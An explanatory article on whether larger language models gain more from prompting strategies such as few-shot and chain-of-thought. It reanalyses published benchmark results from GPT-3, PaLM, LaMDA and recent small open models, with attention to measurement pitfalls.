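# Prompt engineering and model size: why larger language models often gain more, and how to elicit what small open models can do

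## What is measured when a prompt is said to help a model?

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording and structuring a language model's input, called the prompt, to improve its output. A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by calculating with a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A prompting strategy changes the input but not the weights. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that such strategies raised the scores of large models much more than those of small ones, and sometimes made small ones worse. Whether that is true depends partly on which models count as small, which prompt is the starting point, and how the improvement is expressed.

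### Models, prompts and training

In pretraining, its first and longest training stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or a second question, since both are plausible continuations. Developers usually then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. A reasoning model has had further training, often with rewards for correct final answers, and writes out intermediate steps without being asked. *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models* describes the Ministral 3 models, which Mistral AI published in all three variants at each of three sizes.

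Take one arithmetic question: "A library owns 46 chairs. It gives away 9 and buys 4 packs of 6. How many chairs does it own now?" The answer is 61. The main prompt forms look like this:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The question alone |
| Few-shot (here with one example) | "A baker has 30 rolls, sells 12 and bakes 3 trays of 8. How many rolls are there now? Answer: 42." Then the library question |
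| Zero-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) | The library question, then "Work step by step before you give the answer" |
| Few-shot CoT | The baker question with its working, "30 − 12 = 18. 3 × 8 = 24. 18 + 24 = 42. Answer: 42." Then the library question |

The few-shot prompt shows the model the form of the task and of the answer, while the CoT prompts get it to write out its working before it answers. Once the model has written "46 − 9 = 37" and "4 × 6 = 24", both results are in its input when it does the last addition. A model that answers at once has to get from the question to "61" without those intermediate results.

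Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training, usually on examples of one task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32 (the narrow dimension of B and A), B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Both kinds of fine-tuning are in current use. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) lists a rank-32 LoRA adapter that adapts a 27-billion-parameter model for coding agents, and Antares 1B, which Cisco made by further training a 1-billion-parameter IBM model for cybersecurity work. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, includes task-specific fine-tuning among the intended uses of its 0.8-billion-parameter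 model.

Prompting and fine-tuning can both be used for elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has during a test. Safety evaluators depend on elicitation because a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability will record it as absent.

### What counts as small, and as open

A small open model is a language model with downloadable weights and roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer. The cutoff is a convention, but it is also about what one high-end consumer graphics card can hold, since 10 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 20 gigabytes. Everyday usage is looser. The Next Web, in *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI*, called a 30-billion-parameter model "compact". The word makes sense in comparison with Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba previewed in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines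 Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

Several developers publish models on both sides of the line. The table draws on Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, IBM's *Granite 4.1*, and *Introducing Olmicro* from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. A model card is the page of specifications and test scores that accompanies a model.

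| Family | Up to about 10 billion parameters | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B |
| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | E2B, E4B | 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B |
| Granite 4.1 (IBM) | 3B, 8B | 30B |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | none |

The letters in some of these names show which parameters are counted. The "E" in E4B stands for "effective". The model has 4.5 billion effective parameters, or 8 billion including its embedding tables, which are used only for quick lookups. The "A" in 26B-A4B stands for "active". This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3.8 billion of 25.2 billion. Names can also leave parameters out. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, lists Qwen's Qwen4-35B-A3B at 57 billion parameters. The missing 22 billion are probably a separate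 lookup table. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* explains that a computer can leave this table on disk while the model runs.

Total parameters are a safer measure of model size than effective or active parameters. Google DeepMind reports scores of 42.5% for E4B and 88.3% for 26B-A4B on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. Counting only effective or active parameters would put the two models in the same size class, with the stronger one slightly smaller.

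"Open" usually means only that anyone can download the weights. Ai2 also publishes the training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for Olmicro.

Size alone does not determine a model's ability. Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% with its reasoning switched off. Findings about small models from 2022 are therefore about much weaker systems than the small models of 2026. Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences other than size, but not all of them. Ai2 trained all five Olmicro models with one recipe but used more pretraining text for the larger ones, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest.

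### The prompting gain

Write S for a model's score on a test, in percent. The prompting gain is

G = S(with the strategy) − S(with the plain prompt),

in percentage points, and it can be negative. The claim under test is that G is larger for the larger model.

Which model gains more from a prompt can depend on the unit of measurement. In an invented example, a prompting strategy raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 48% and a large model's from 85% to 90%. The small model gains more percentage points (8 versus 5), but the large model's error rate falls by a larger proportion (33% versus 13%).

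| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 8 | 5 |
| Gain as a share of the plain score | 20% | 6% |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 13% | 33% |
| Factor by which the odds of a right answer rise | 1.38 | 1.59 |

The third row divides each model's gain by its initial errors (8/60 for the small model and 5/15 for the large one). The fourth compares the number of right answers per wrong answer before and after. All four rows use the same four scores, but the small model gains more on the first two rows and the large model gains more on the last two.

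The share of errors removed is useful to someone who has to correct a model's mistakes by hand, while points are useful to someone counting finished tasks. Points are the most convenient default because anyone can recompute them from two published scores. But if a size effect appears in points but not in the share of errors removed, or the reverse, the models' different starting scores may explain it, and the result is weak evidence about how the two models respond to prompts.

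### Floors and ceilings

Very low and very high starting scores can both make a prompt's benefit hard to measure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a strategy that raises k by 10 points raises the score by only 7.5 points. IBM's *granite 4.1 3b* lists a score of 31.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. By this formula, the model knew about 9% of the answers.

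G fails as a measure when a model scores at chance. Ai2 reports that the largest model in the Pythia suite, widely used since 2023 to study how models learn, scores around chance on the four-option exam MMLU. A strategy could improve how such a model handles the questions in several ways without changing its score, and G would be near zero. This floor effect biases results towards the claim that small models gain less. The floor has also shifted to smaller models. Ai2 reports that even the 275-million-parameter Olmicro answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

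Score ceilings can bias the comparison the other way, toward small models. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, IBM reports 86.9%, 92.5% and 94.2% for the 3-, 8- and 30-billion-parameter Granite models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. Any further strategy could add at most 13.1 points to the smallest model's score and 5.8 to the largest's, so a researcher using this test would probably find that small models gain more, whether or not they do in general. The room for improvement also depends on the test. On GSM Symbolic, which rewrites such problems with new names and numbers, the 30-billion-parameter model scores 75.7% and the 3-billion one 81.3%, so the larger model has more room to improve.

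A fair comparison needs tasks on which both models start with scores well above the minimum and well below the maximum. Such tasks may be hard to find when the models differ greatly in ability.

### The plain prompt

G is the difference between the score with the strategy and the score with the plain prompt, so it depends on both prompts. Suppose a small model scores 30% on word problems when the prompt is the bare question, partly because the scoring program cannot read the format of some answers. Adding a line that asks for the final number alone on the last line raises the score to 42%. A CoT prompt with the same line raises it to 44%. The gain from CoT is then 14 points over the bare question, but only 2 points over the question with the added line.

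Current models complicate this further, because they can respond to the same bare question in different ways. Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning unless the user changes a setting. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 does so only if a special marker is placed at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A request to work step by step might therefore help Gemma 4 E4B a good deal and Qwen3.5-4B hardly at all, and the difference would have nothing to do with their sizes.

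Published scores seldom show how much a prompt helps, since developers choose prompts to suit each test. IBM scores Granite with five worked examples on MMLU, eight on GSM8K and zero-shot CoT on GPQA, but lists no plain-prompt scores alongside them, so a reader cannot compute G. Sometimes the prompt also differs between models in the same row of a table. On MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures, Qwen ran its own model with one fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. For competing models, it reported the better of two runs, one with the boxed format and one without. This favors the competitors and means the scores are not directly comparable.

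### How much of a gain is noise

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample would have given another score. For a model that answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, has 164 problems. At a score of 50%, its standard error is 3.9 points, and a 95% interval extends 7.7 points to either side. A year's two AIME papers have 30 problems in total, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. The 5-point difference between Gemma 4 E2B and E4B on AIME amounts to one and a half problems.

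IBM has published two sets of HumanEval scores for the same three Granite models:

| Granite 4.1 model | IBM, model card | IBM, product page | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 81.71% | 79.27% | −4 |
| 8B | 85.37% | 87.20% | +3 |
| 30B | 88.41% | 89.63% | +2 |

A different prompt, different scoring code or chance in token sampling could each produce shifts of this size. Yet if someone labelled the columns "plain prompt" and "new strategy", the table would look like modest evidence for the size effect, because the smallest model loses 2.4 points and the two larger ones gain.

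Showing that larger models gain more takes more data than measuring a single gain, because it means comparing two gains and so involves four scores, each with its own error. In the invented example, the gains differ by 3 points. If each score came from a separate set of 164 items, the standard error of that difference would be 6.6 points, more than twice the difference. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 3,100 items per score.

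Running both prompts on the same items reduces the standard error considerably. The gain and its standard error then depend on how many items the strategy fixes and how many it breaks. If it fixes 20 of 164 items and breaks 7, the gain is 7.9 points with a standard error of 3.1, compared with about 5.5 for two separate samples. This calculation requires results for each item, which a table of averages does not contain.

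Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma 4, and Qwen recommends the same for general use of Qwen3.5-4B in its reasoning mode. At that setting, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but not the error that comes from having too few questions.

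Choosing the best of several prompts adds another bias. If two prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher score will overstate the true one by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 2 points on a test like HumanEval at 50%. With ten prompts, the bias is 1.5 standard errors, or 6 points. Prompts tested on the same items share some of their errors, so the real bias is usually smaller, but it always inflates the strategy's score. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring the gain on another.

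## Where does the claim that larger models gain more come from?

The claim rests mainly on two sets of experiments. In 2020, OpenAI found that worked examples in the prompt helped larger versions of GPT-3 more than smaller ones. In 2022, a team at Google reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped very large models a great deal and made many small ones worse. Both teams published their scores by model size, so anyone can compute the gain from prompting for each model and check the conclusions.

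### Few-shot prompting in GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight base models, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the largest is GPT-3. The team tested each model zero-shot and few-shot. The few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, about as many as fit in the models' 2,048-token input limit.

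Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them widened. Brown and colleagues took this to suggest that larger models are better at learning a task from the prompt, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Results on SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks, followed the same general pattern, with 32 examples in each few-shot prompt.

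| Parameters | Zero-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 50.2 | +9.6 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 56.2 | +8.8 |
| 760M | 46.8 | 56.8 | +10.0 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 | 60.0 | +10.4 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 64.3 | +14.2 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 63.6 | +11.3 |
| 13B | 54.4 | 66.9 | +12.5 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 73.2 | +15.0 |

The gain from examples rises from about 10 points for the smallest model to about 15 for the largest, which is 1,400 times bigger, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model gains almost as much as the largest. But some of these gains have little to do with ability. One of the eight tasks, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score about 50%, yet all eight models score 0 zero-shot, which suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring. Without that task, the gain is 3.7 points for the smallest model and 9.2 for the largest.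 The smallest model also scores 0 zero-shot on a second task, CommitmentBank. Without either task, the examples lower the smallest model's average by 1.4 points and raise the largest model's by 6.6. The effect of size is therefore clearer than in the published averages.

The effect of few-shot prompting also varies a lot between tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, few-shot prompting lowers the 125-million-parameter model's score from 42.7% to 22.0% and raises GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. This is an early and clear case of a prompt that harms a small model. But not all small models are harmed, as the 2.7-billion-parameter model gains 11.0 points, slightly more than GPT-3. The few-shot prompt also used a fill-in-the-blank format that the zero-shot prompt lacked, so the gain reflects both the examples and the format.

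Brown and colleagues wrote only that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores "often" grows with model size, and on some tasks it shrinks. On the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model gains 15.7 points from few-shot prompting and GPT-3 gains only 6.9. GPT-3 has less room to improve, but it also removes a smaller share of its errors (19% versus 27%). On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model gains 40 points and GPT-3 gains 23, because GPT-3 reaches 100%.

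### Eight worked examples

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared plain few-shot prompting with few-shot CoT, using the same example questions for both. The team wrote eight short arithmetic problems about everyday things, used them as the examples for four of its five sets of math word problems, and did not tune their wording.

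They tested three families of models at several sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3, in versions with instruction training, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They added two single models, Google's UL2 and OpenAI's code model Codex, whose size they did not give. These are the scores on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Plain few-shot (%) | Few-shot CoT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
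| | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

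All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer lose accuracy with CoT, and all the others gain. The losses are small in points because these models have little accuracy to lose. A model that starts at 2.2% cannot lose more than 2.2 points. GPT 350M solved about 29 problems with the plain prompt and 7 with CoT, so it lost three quarters of its right answers, but it failed nearly every problem with either prompt. PaLM 8B's loss of 0.8 points is within sampling error.

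The gains seem to come from the written steps themselves. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA 137B on GSM8K with prompts that kept only some features of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning. It scored 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. All three scores are close to the plain prompt's 6.5% and far below full CoT's 14.3%. If the benefit depends on the content of the steps, a model that writes bad steps should gain little from them. Wei and colleagues found fluent but illogical chains of thought in the smaller models' output.

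To check whether the result depended on the particular examples, two other co-authors wrote their own versions of the working. LaMDA 137B's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6% across the three writers, and its score on a task about tracking coin flips ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%. But these checks all used LaMDA 137B, so the finding that CoT harms small models rests on a single set of worked examples for each task. A different set might have suited those models better.

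### Why the small models failed

To find out what extra size adds, Wei and colleagues sorted 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong answers by type. Twenty came from misunderstanding the question, 18 left out one step, and the other 7 included invented facts, repetitive text and misplaced numbers. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each type. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

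This evidence is weaker than it may seem. PaLM 62B gets 70.1% of GSM8K wrong with CoT and PaLM 540B gets 43.1% wrong, so the larger model must correct at least 38.5% of the smaller one's errors, whatever their type. PaLM 62B had also gained 20 points from CoT, so its mistakes can help explain why it does worse than PaLM 540B, but they are little help in explaining why an 8-billion-parameter model gains nothing.

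Wei and colleagues made three observations about the smaller models:

- They fail even at easy symbol tasks, such as joining the last letters of two names, when the examples show exactly which steps to copy.
- They are weak at arithmetic itself, apart from any difficulty in understanding the question.
- They often never give a final answer that a scoring program can read, because they repeat themselves or their reasoning never reaches a conclusion.

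The results with a calculator support the point about arithmetic. The team used a short Python program to correct the arithmetic in each chain of thought. On MAWPS, which contains mostly simple word problems, UL2 20B scored 16.6% with the plain prompt, 19.1% with CoT and 42.7% with CoT and the calculator. The calculator raised PaLM 540B's score only from 93.3% to 93.5%. UL2 often set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong, so its CoT score understated how much useful reasoning the prompt had drawn out. The calculator helped much less on the harder GSM8K, where UL2 rose from 4.4% to 6.9%.

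### Is there a threshold at 100 billion parameters?

The most widely repeated conclusion of the chain-of-thought paper is that the method helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues say more cautiously that it hurts most models below 10 billion. The GSM8K scores fit the cautious claim but not the 100 billion threshold, since PaLM 62B gains 20 points. Results on other tasks fit that threshold even less well.

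| Model | Task | Plain (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 7.3 | 73.7 | +66.4 |
| LaMDA 68B | MultiArith | 8.7 | 32.4 | +23.7 |
| UL2 20B | SayCan (planning a robot's actions) | 20.0 | 41.7 | +21.7 |
| UL2 20B | CSQA (commonsense questions) | 34.2 | 51.4 | +17.2 |
| PaLM 8B | Sports understanding | 55.1 | 75.2 | +20.1 |
| PaLM 8B | MultiArith | 4.2 | 15.8 | +11.6 |
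| GPT 175B | CSQA | 79.5 | 73.5 | −6.0 |

In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence is plausible, for example one in which a soccer player catches a pass in an American football game. The worked examples name the player's sport, name the sport the action belongs to, and compare them. With these examples, PaLM 8B gains more percentage points than PaLM 540B, which goes from 80.5% to 95.4%, but the larger model eliminates a larger share of its errors (76% versus 45%). By either measure, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2022 could make good use of a chain of thought when the steps were short and the facts familiar.

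The models tested were also too far apart in size to place a threshold at 100 billion parameters. The GPT family goes from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, LaMDA from 8 to 68 billion, and PaLM from 8 to 62 billion. The only model known to fall within those gaps is UL2 20B, whose gain on GSM8K was about four problems. If there was one threshold for GSM8K, it was somewhere within those gaps for PaLM and GPT.

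The figure of 100 billion spread further through a survey with the same first author, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they apply the same idea to prompting strategies that help only above some size. In their text, CoT starts to help at roughly 100 billion parameters, but their table of abilities lists 68 billion for LaMDA on math word problems and 62 billion for PaLM on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The table also lists a prompting method called "Ask me anything" at 6 billion. They write that such figures are not fixed, since better data or training might produce the same ability in a smaller model.

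### Scores below chance

Some of the small models' scores are too low for bad reasoning alone to explain. On StrategyQA, a model that answered yes or no at random would score about 50%. GPT 350M scores 20.6% with the plain prompt and 0.9% with CoT. Picking the wrong answer to 99% of yes-or-no questions is as hard as picking the right answer to 99% of them, so most of its output probably contained no yes or no that the scoring program could find. If half its readable answers were right, about 41% of its answers were readable with the plain prompt and about 2% with CoT.

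LaMDA 420M shows a milder version of this, dropping from 46.4% to 24.9%. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, it falls from 23.5%, slightly above chance, to 8.3%.

A small model can therefore lose points on a CoT prompt by reasoning its way to a wrong answer or by failing to finish with a readable answer. A clearer answer format or a second request for the final answer might fix an unreadable response but would not fix bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues noticed the unreadable answers but did not report how common they were at each size, so it is impossible to tell from their scores how much each problem contributed.

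Plain prompts can cause the same problem. On the sports task, GPT 1.3B and GPT 6.7B both score 0.0% with the plain prompt. With CoT, they score 26.9% and 4.4%, respectively. These count as prompting gains by the usual definition, even though both models still do worse than a coin toss.

### "Let's think step by step"

A model given worked examples has to follow their pattern as well as reason about the question. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples and started the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step". Once the model had written its reasoning, they fed the whole text back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and took the answer from what followed. This second request reduces the risk that a model reasons well but never states its answer.

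The sentence helped very large models about as much as the worked examples did. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002, the 175-billion-parameter GPT model from the previous experiments, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, and PaLM 540B rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. The sentence made little difference on one-step arithmetic and did not help with commonsense questions.

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models with between 0.3 and 540 billion parameters, and reported that zero-shot scores improve more with size when the sentence is in the prompt. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues list the benefit as starting at 175 billion parameters. This figure has the same weakness as the threshold for worked examples, because the next GPT model down is much smaller.

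Their results also show how much the choice of plain prompt matters, even for a very large model. On StrategyQA, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% zero-shot when the prompt ended with a phrase tailored to the answer format, and 54.3% when it ended with "The answer is". Adding step-by-step reasoning brought these scores to 54.8% and 52.3%, a gain of 42.1 points with the first phrase and a loss of 2.0 points with the second.

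### What else differed between the small and large models

The models in these experiments differed in more than size. In the GPT family, the three smaller models belonged to an earlier series than the largest, text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021 and the earlier series on data up to October 2019. Newer instruction training may explain some of the contrast on GSM8K between −1.6 points at 6.7 billion parameters and +31.3 at 175 billion.

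Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also rises with size. PaLM 540B took 68 times as much as PaLM 8B. Comparing models within one family cannot separate the effect of parameters from that of compute, but comparing models across families can partly separate them. The three models below are close in size. The last two columns cover the five math and five commonsense benchmarks on which Wei and colleagues tested them. The training figures come from the survey by Wei and colleagues.

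| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Benchmarks with a gain from CoT | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 of 10 | +3.8 |
| GPT 6.7B | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 of 10 | +0.2 |
| LaMDA 8B | 132 billion | 0.7 × 10²² | 3 of 10 | −1.1 |

The models with more compute also had larger average gains. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and more than half of PaLM 8B's average gain comes from the sports task. Still, parameter count alone probably doesn't decide whether CoT helps, since PaLM 8B gained on most of the benchmarks in the table, while LaMDA and GPT models of about that size mostly did worse with CoT.

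Compute doesn't fully explain the gains either. LaMDA 137B has more than twice as many parameters as PaLM 62B and took almost twice as much compute, yet it gained 7.8 points on GSM8K, compared with 20.3 for PaLM 62B. According to the survey, PaLM may do better than its size implies because its training data contained more computer code and more languages, and because it splits numbers into single digits.

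The models' starting scores also complicate the comparison. On GSM8K, every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored close to zero without CoT. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, CoT raised PaLM 8B's score by 4.8 points from 41.8%, while PaLM 62B lost 2.3 points and PaLM 540B stayed at 94.1%. With 562 problems, the 4.8-point gain could be sampling error, but there is no sign that CoT harmed the small model.

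The best evidence for a size effect comes from MultiArith, because PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B started there with almost equally low scores. With the plain prompt, they solved 4.2% and 7.3% of the 600 problems. CoT raised PaLM 8B to 15.8% and PaLM 62B to 73.7%. Neither a ceiling nor the difference in starting scores can account for a gap that large, and both models were trained on the same number of tokens. The larger PaLM model therefore gained much more from the same eight examples on multi-step arithmetic.

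## Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The pattern holds for some models and prompts but not for others. Since 2024, researchers have found small models that lose accuracy with CoT prompting while larger models in the same family gain, much as in the 2022 experiments. They have also found prompting strategies that help small models more than large ones. Many recent models, including small ones, gain little from CoT prompting because their training already leads them to write out steps.

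### A code model that gets worse with CoT

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from Alibaba, at three sizes. They gave each model Python problems with and without one extra comment line, "# Think step by step before implementing". They tested both base and instruction-tuned models, so the effect of size can be separated from that of instruction training. These are the scores on the 164 problems of HumanEval:

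| Version | Parameters | Plain prompt (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| | 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| | 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.5B | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| | 7B | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| | 14B | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

Both the base and the instruction-tuned models fit the claim that larger models gain more. The 14-billion-parameter base model gains twice as many points as the 1.5-billion one and removes a larger share of its errors (34% versus 15%). Among the instruction-tuned models, the smallest solves 25 fewer problems, while the 7-billion model solves one fewer and the 14-billion model four more, both within sampling error. The smallest instruction-tuned model also loses 3.6 points on MBPP, a set of 500 Python problems, and 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, though the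 LiveCodeBench loss could be chance. Ghoshal and colleagues tested the two larger sizes only on HumanEval.

The base models' gains may have little to do with reasoning. Ghoshal and colleagues tried 11 comment lines with the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on half of HumanEval, and all of them raised its score. The model scored 4.9% with the plain prompt, 15.9% with the CoT line, and 22.0% with "# Use type hints throughout", which asks only for labels on the program's data. Almost any comment may signal to a base model that finished code should follow. The plain prompt probably understates what these models can do, since the 14-billion base model solves fewer problems with it than the 7-billion one.

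### What truncation explains

Ghoshal and colleagues limited every output to 512 tokens. A model that writes a long explanation first can reach that limit before it finishes the program, and its answer then fails even if the reasoning is sound. To measure how often this happened on HumanEval, they recorded the length of each output and counted an output as truncated if it reached the limit without a complete block of code.

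| Model | Prompt | Average tokens | Truncated (%) | Correct among the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | Plain | 317 | 48.2 | 19 |
| | CoT | 253 | 38.4 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | Plain | 227 | 1.2 | 66.7 |
| | CoT | 339 | 9.1 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | Plain | 169 | 0.6 | 68 |
| | CoT | 171 | 0.0 | 65 |

With CoT, the instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote about 50% more text, and the number of truncated outputs, all of which failed, rose from 2 to 15. The plain prompt solves about two thirds of problems, so the 13 additional truncations should account for about 9 fewer correct answers, or 5 points, which is roughly a third of the 15.2-point loss.

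The rest of the loss comes from programs that fit within the limit. Among these, accuracy fell by 14.4 points, from 66.7% to 52.3%. Only part of this drop can be explained by CoT cutting off the outputs for easy problems and leaving harder ones behind. Even if the plain prompt had solved all 15 problems that CoT truncated, it would have solved about 62% of the others, 10 points more than CoT did. These figures imply a total loss of about 18 points, so they probably come from a slightly different run than the main scores. A higher token limit would therefore recover some of the lost accuracy but probably not most of it.

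Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that an instruction-tuned model treats the CoT comment as an instruction to write an explanation, which then interferes with the code. They did not test this directly, but the results for DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are consistent with it. Its 1.3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model starts from a similar score (67.7%), but the CoT comment lengthens its output by only 2 tokens and lowers its score by 1.8 points, which is within sampling error. The model seems not to have followed the instruction. Ghoshal and colleagues think its instruction training may have used mostly code without explanation, while Qwen's included more explanation, but they had no access to either company's training data.

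The contrast with DeepSeek shows that neither a small size nor a middling starting score is enough to make CoT harmful. Not every addition to the prompt harmed the small Qwen model, either. On half of HumanEval (82 problems), the line "# As an expert Python programmer" raised its score from 47.6% to 56.1%, while the CoT line lowered it to 34.1%. The seven-problem gain is probably inflated, because that line was the best of 11 tried on the same problems.

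### Two other tests of examples and rules

Worked examples and detailed rules can worsen small models' output too. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), Morsy and Zirikly had five models write maqamat, a classical Arabic form of storytelling in rhymed prose. The models received the topic alone, the topic with excerpts from classical maqamat, or the topic with a list of stylistic rules. Each model wrote 70 texts per prompt, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated their overall quality from 1 to 5.

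| Model | Topic alone | With excerpts | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| ALLaM 7B | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 2.33 | 2.87 | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.16 | 4.11 | 4.24 |

Qwen3 8B loses half a point with either addition and ends up near the bottom of the scale, while GPT-4o gains about half a point. But ALLaM, a model specialized in Arabic, improves with both additions despite having only 7 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B starts at the lowest possible rating, so its scores could not have dropped even if the additions did harm.

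GPT-4o's gain is less certain than Qwen's loss. In a second table in the paper, GPT-4o's overall score is above 4 with all three prompts and highest with the topic alone, which contradicts the figures above. Two human readers compared a smaller set of texts and preferred those written with excerpts or rules.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random 8-puzzles, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. The models had to list the moves without running code. With the rules alone, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini each solved about 8%. Three worked examples raised GPT-5-Thinking to 22%, and three examples that followed a simple search procedure raised it to 30%. GPT-5-mini solved fewer puzzles with either set of examples, and more often gave up or asked for clarification.

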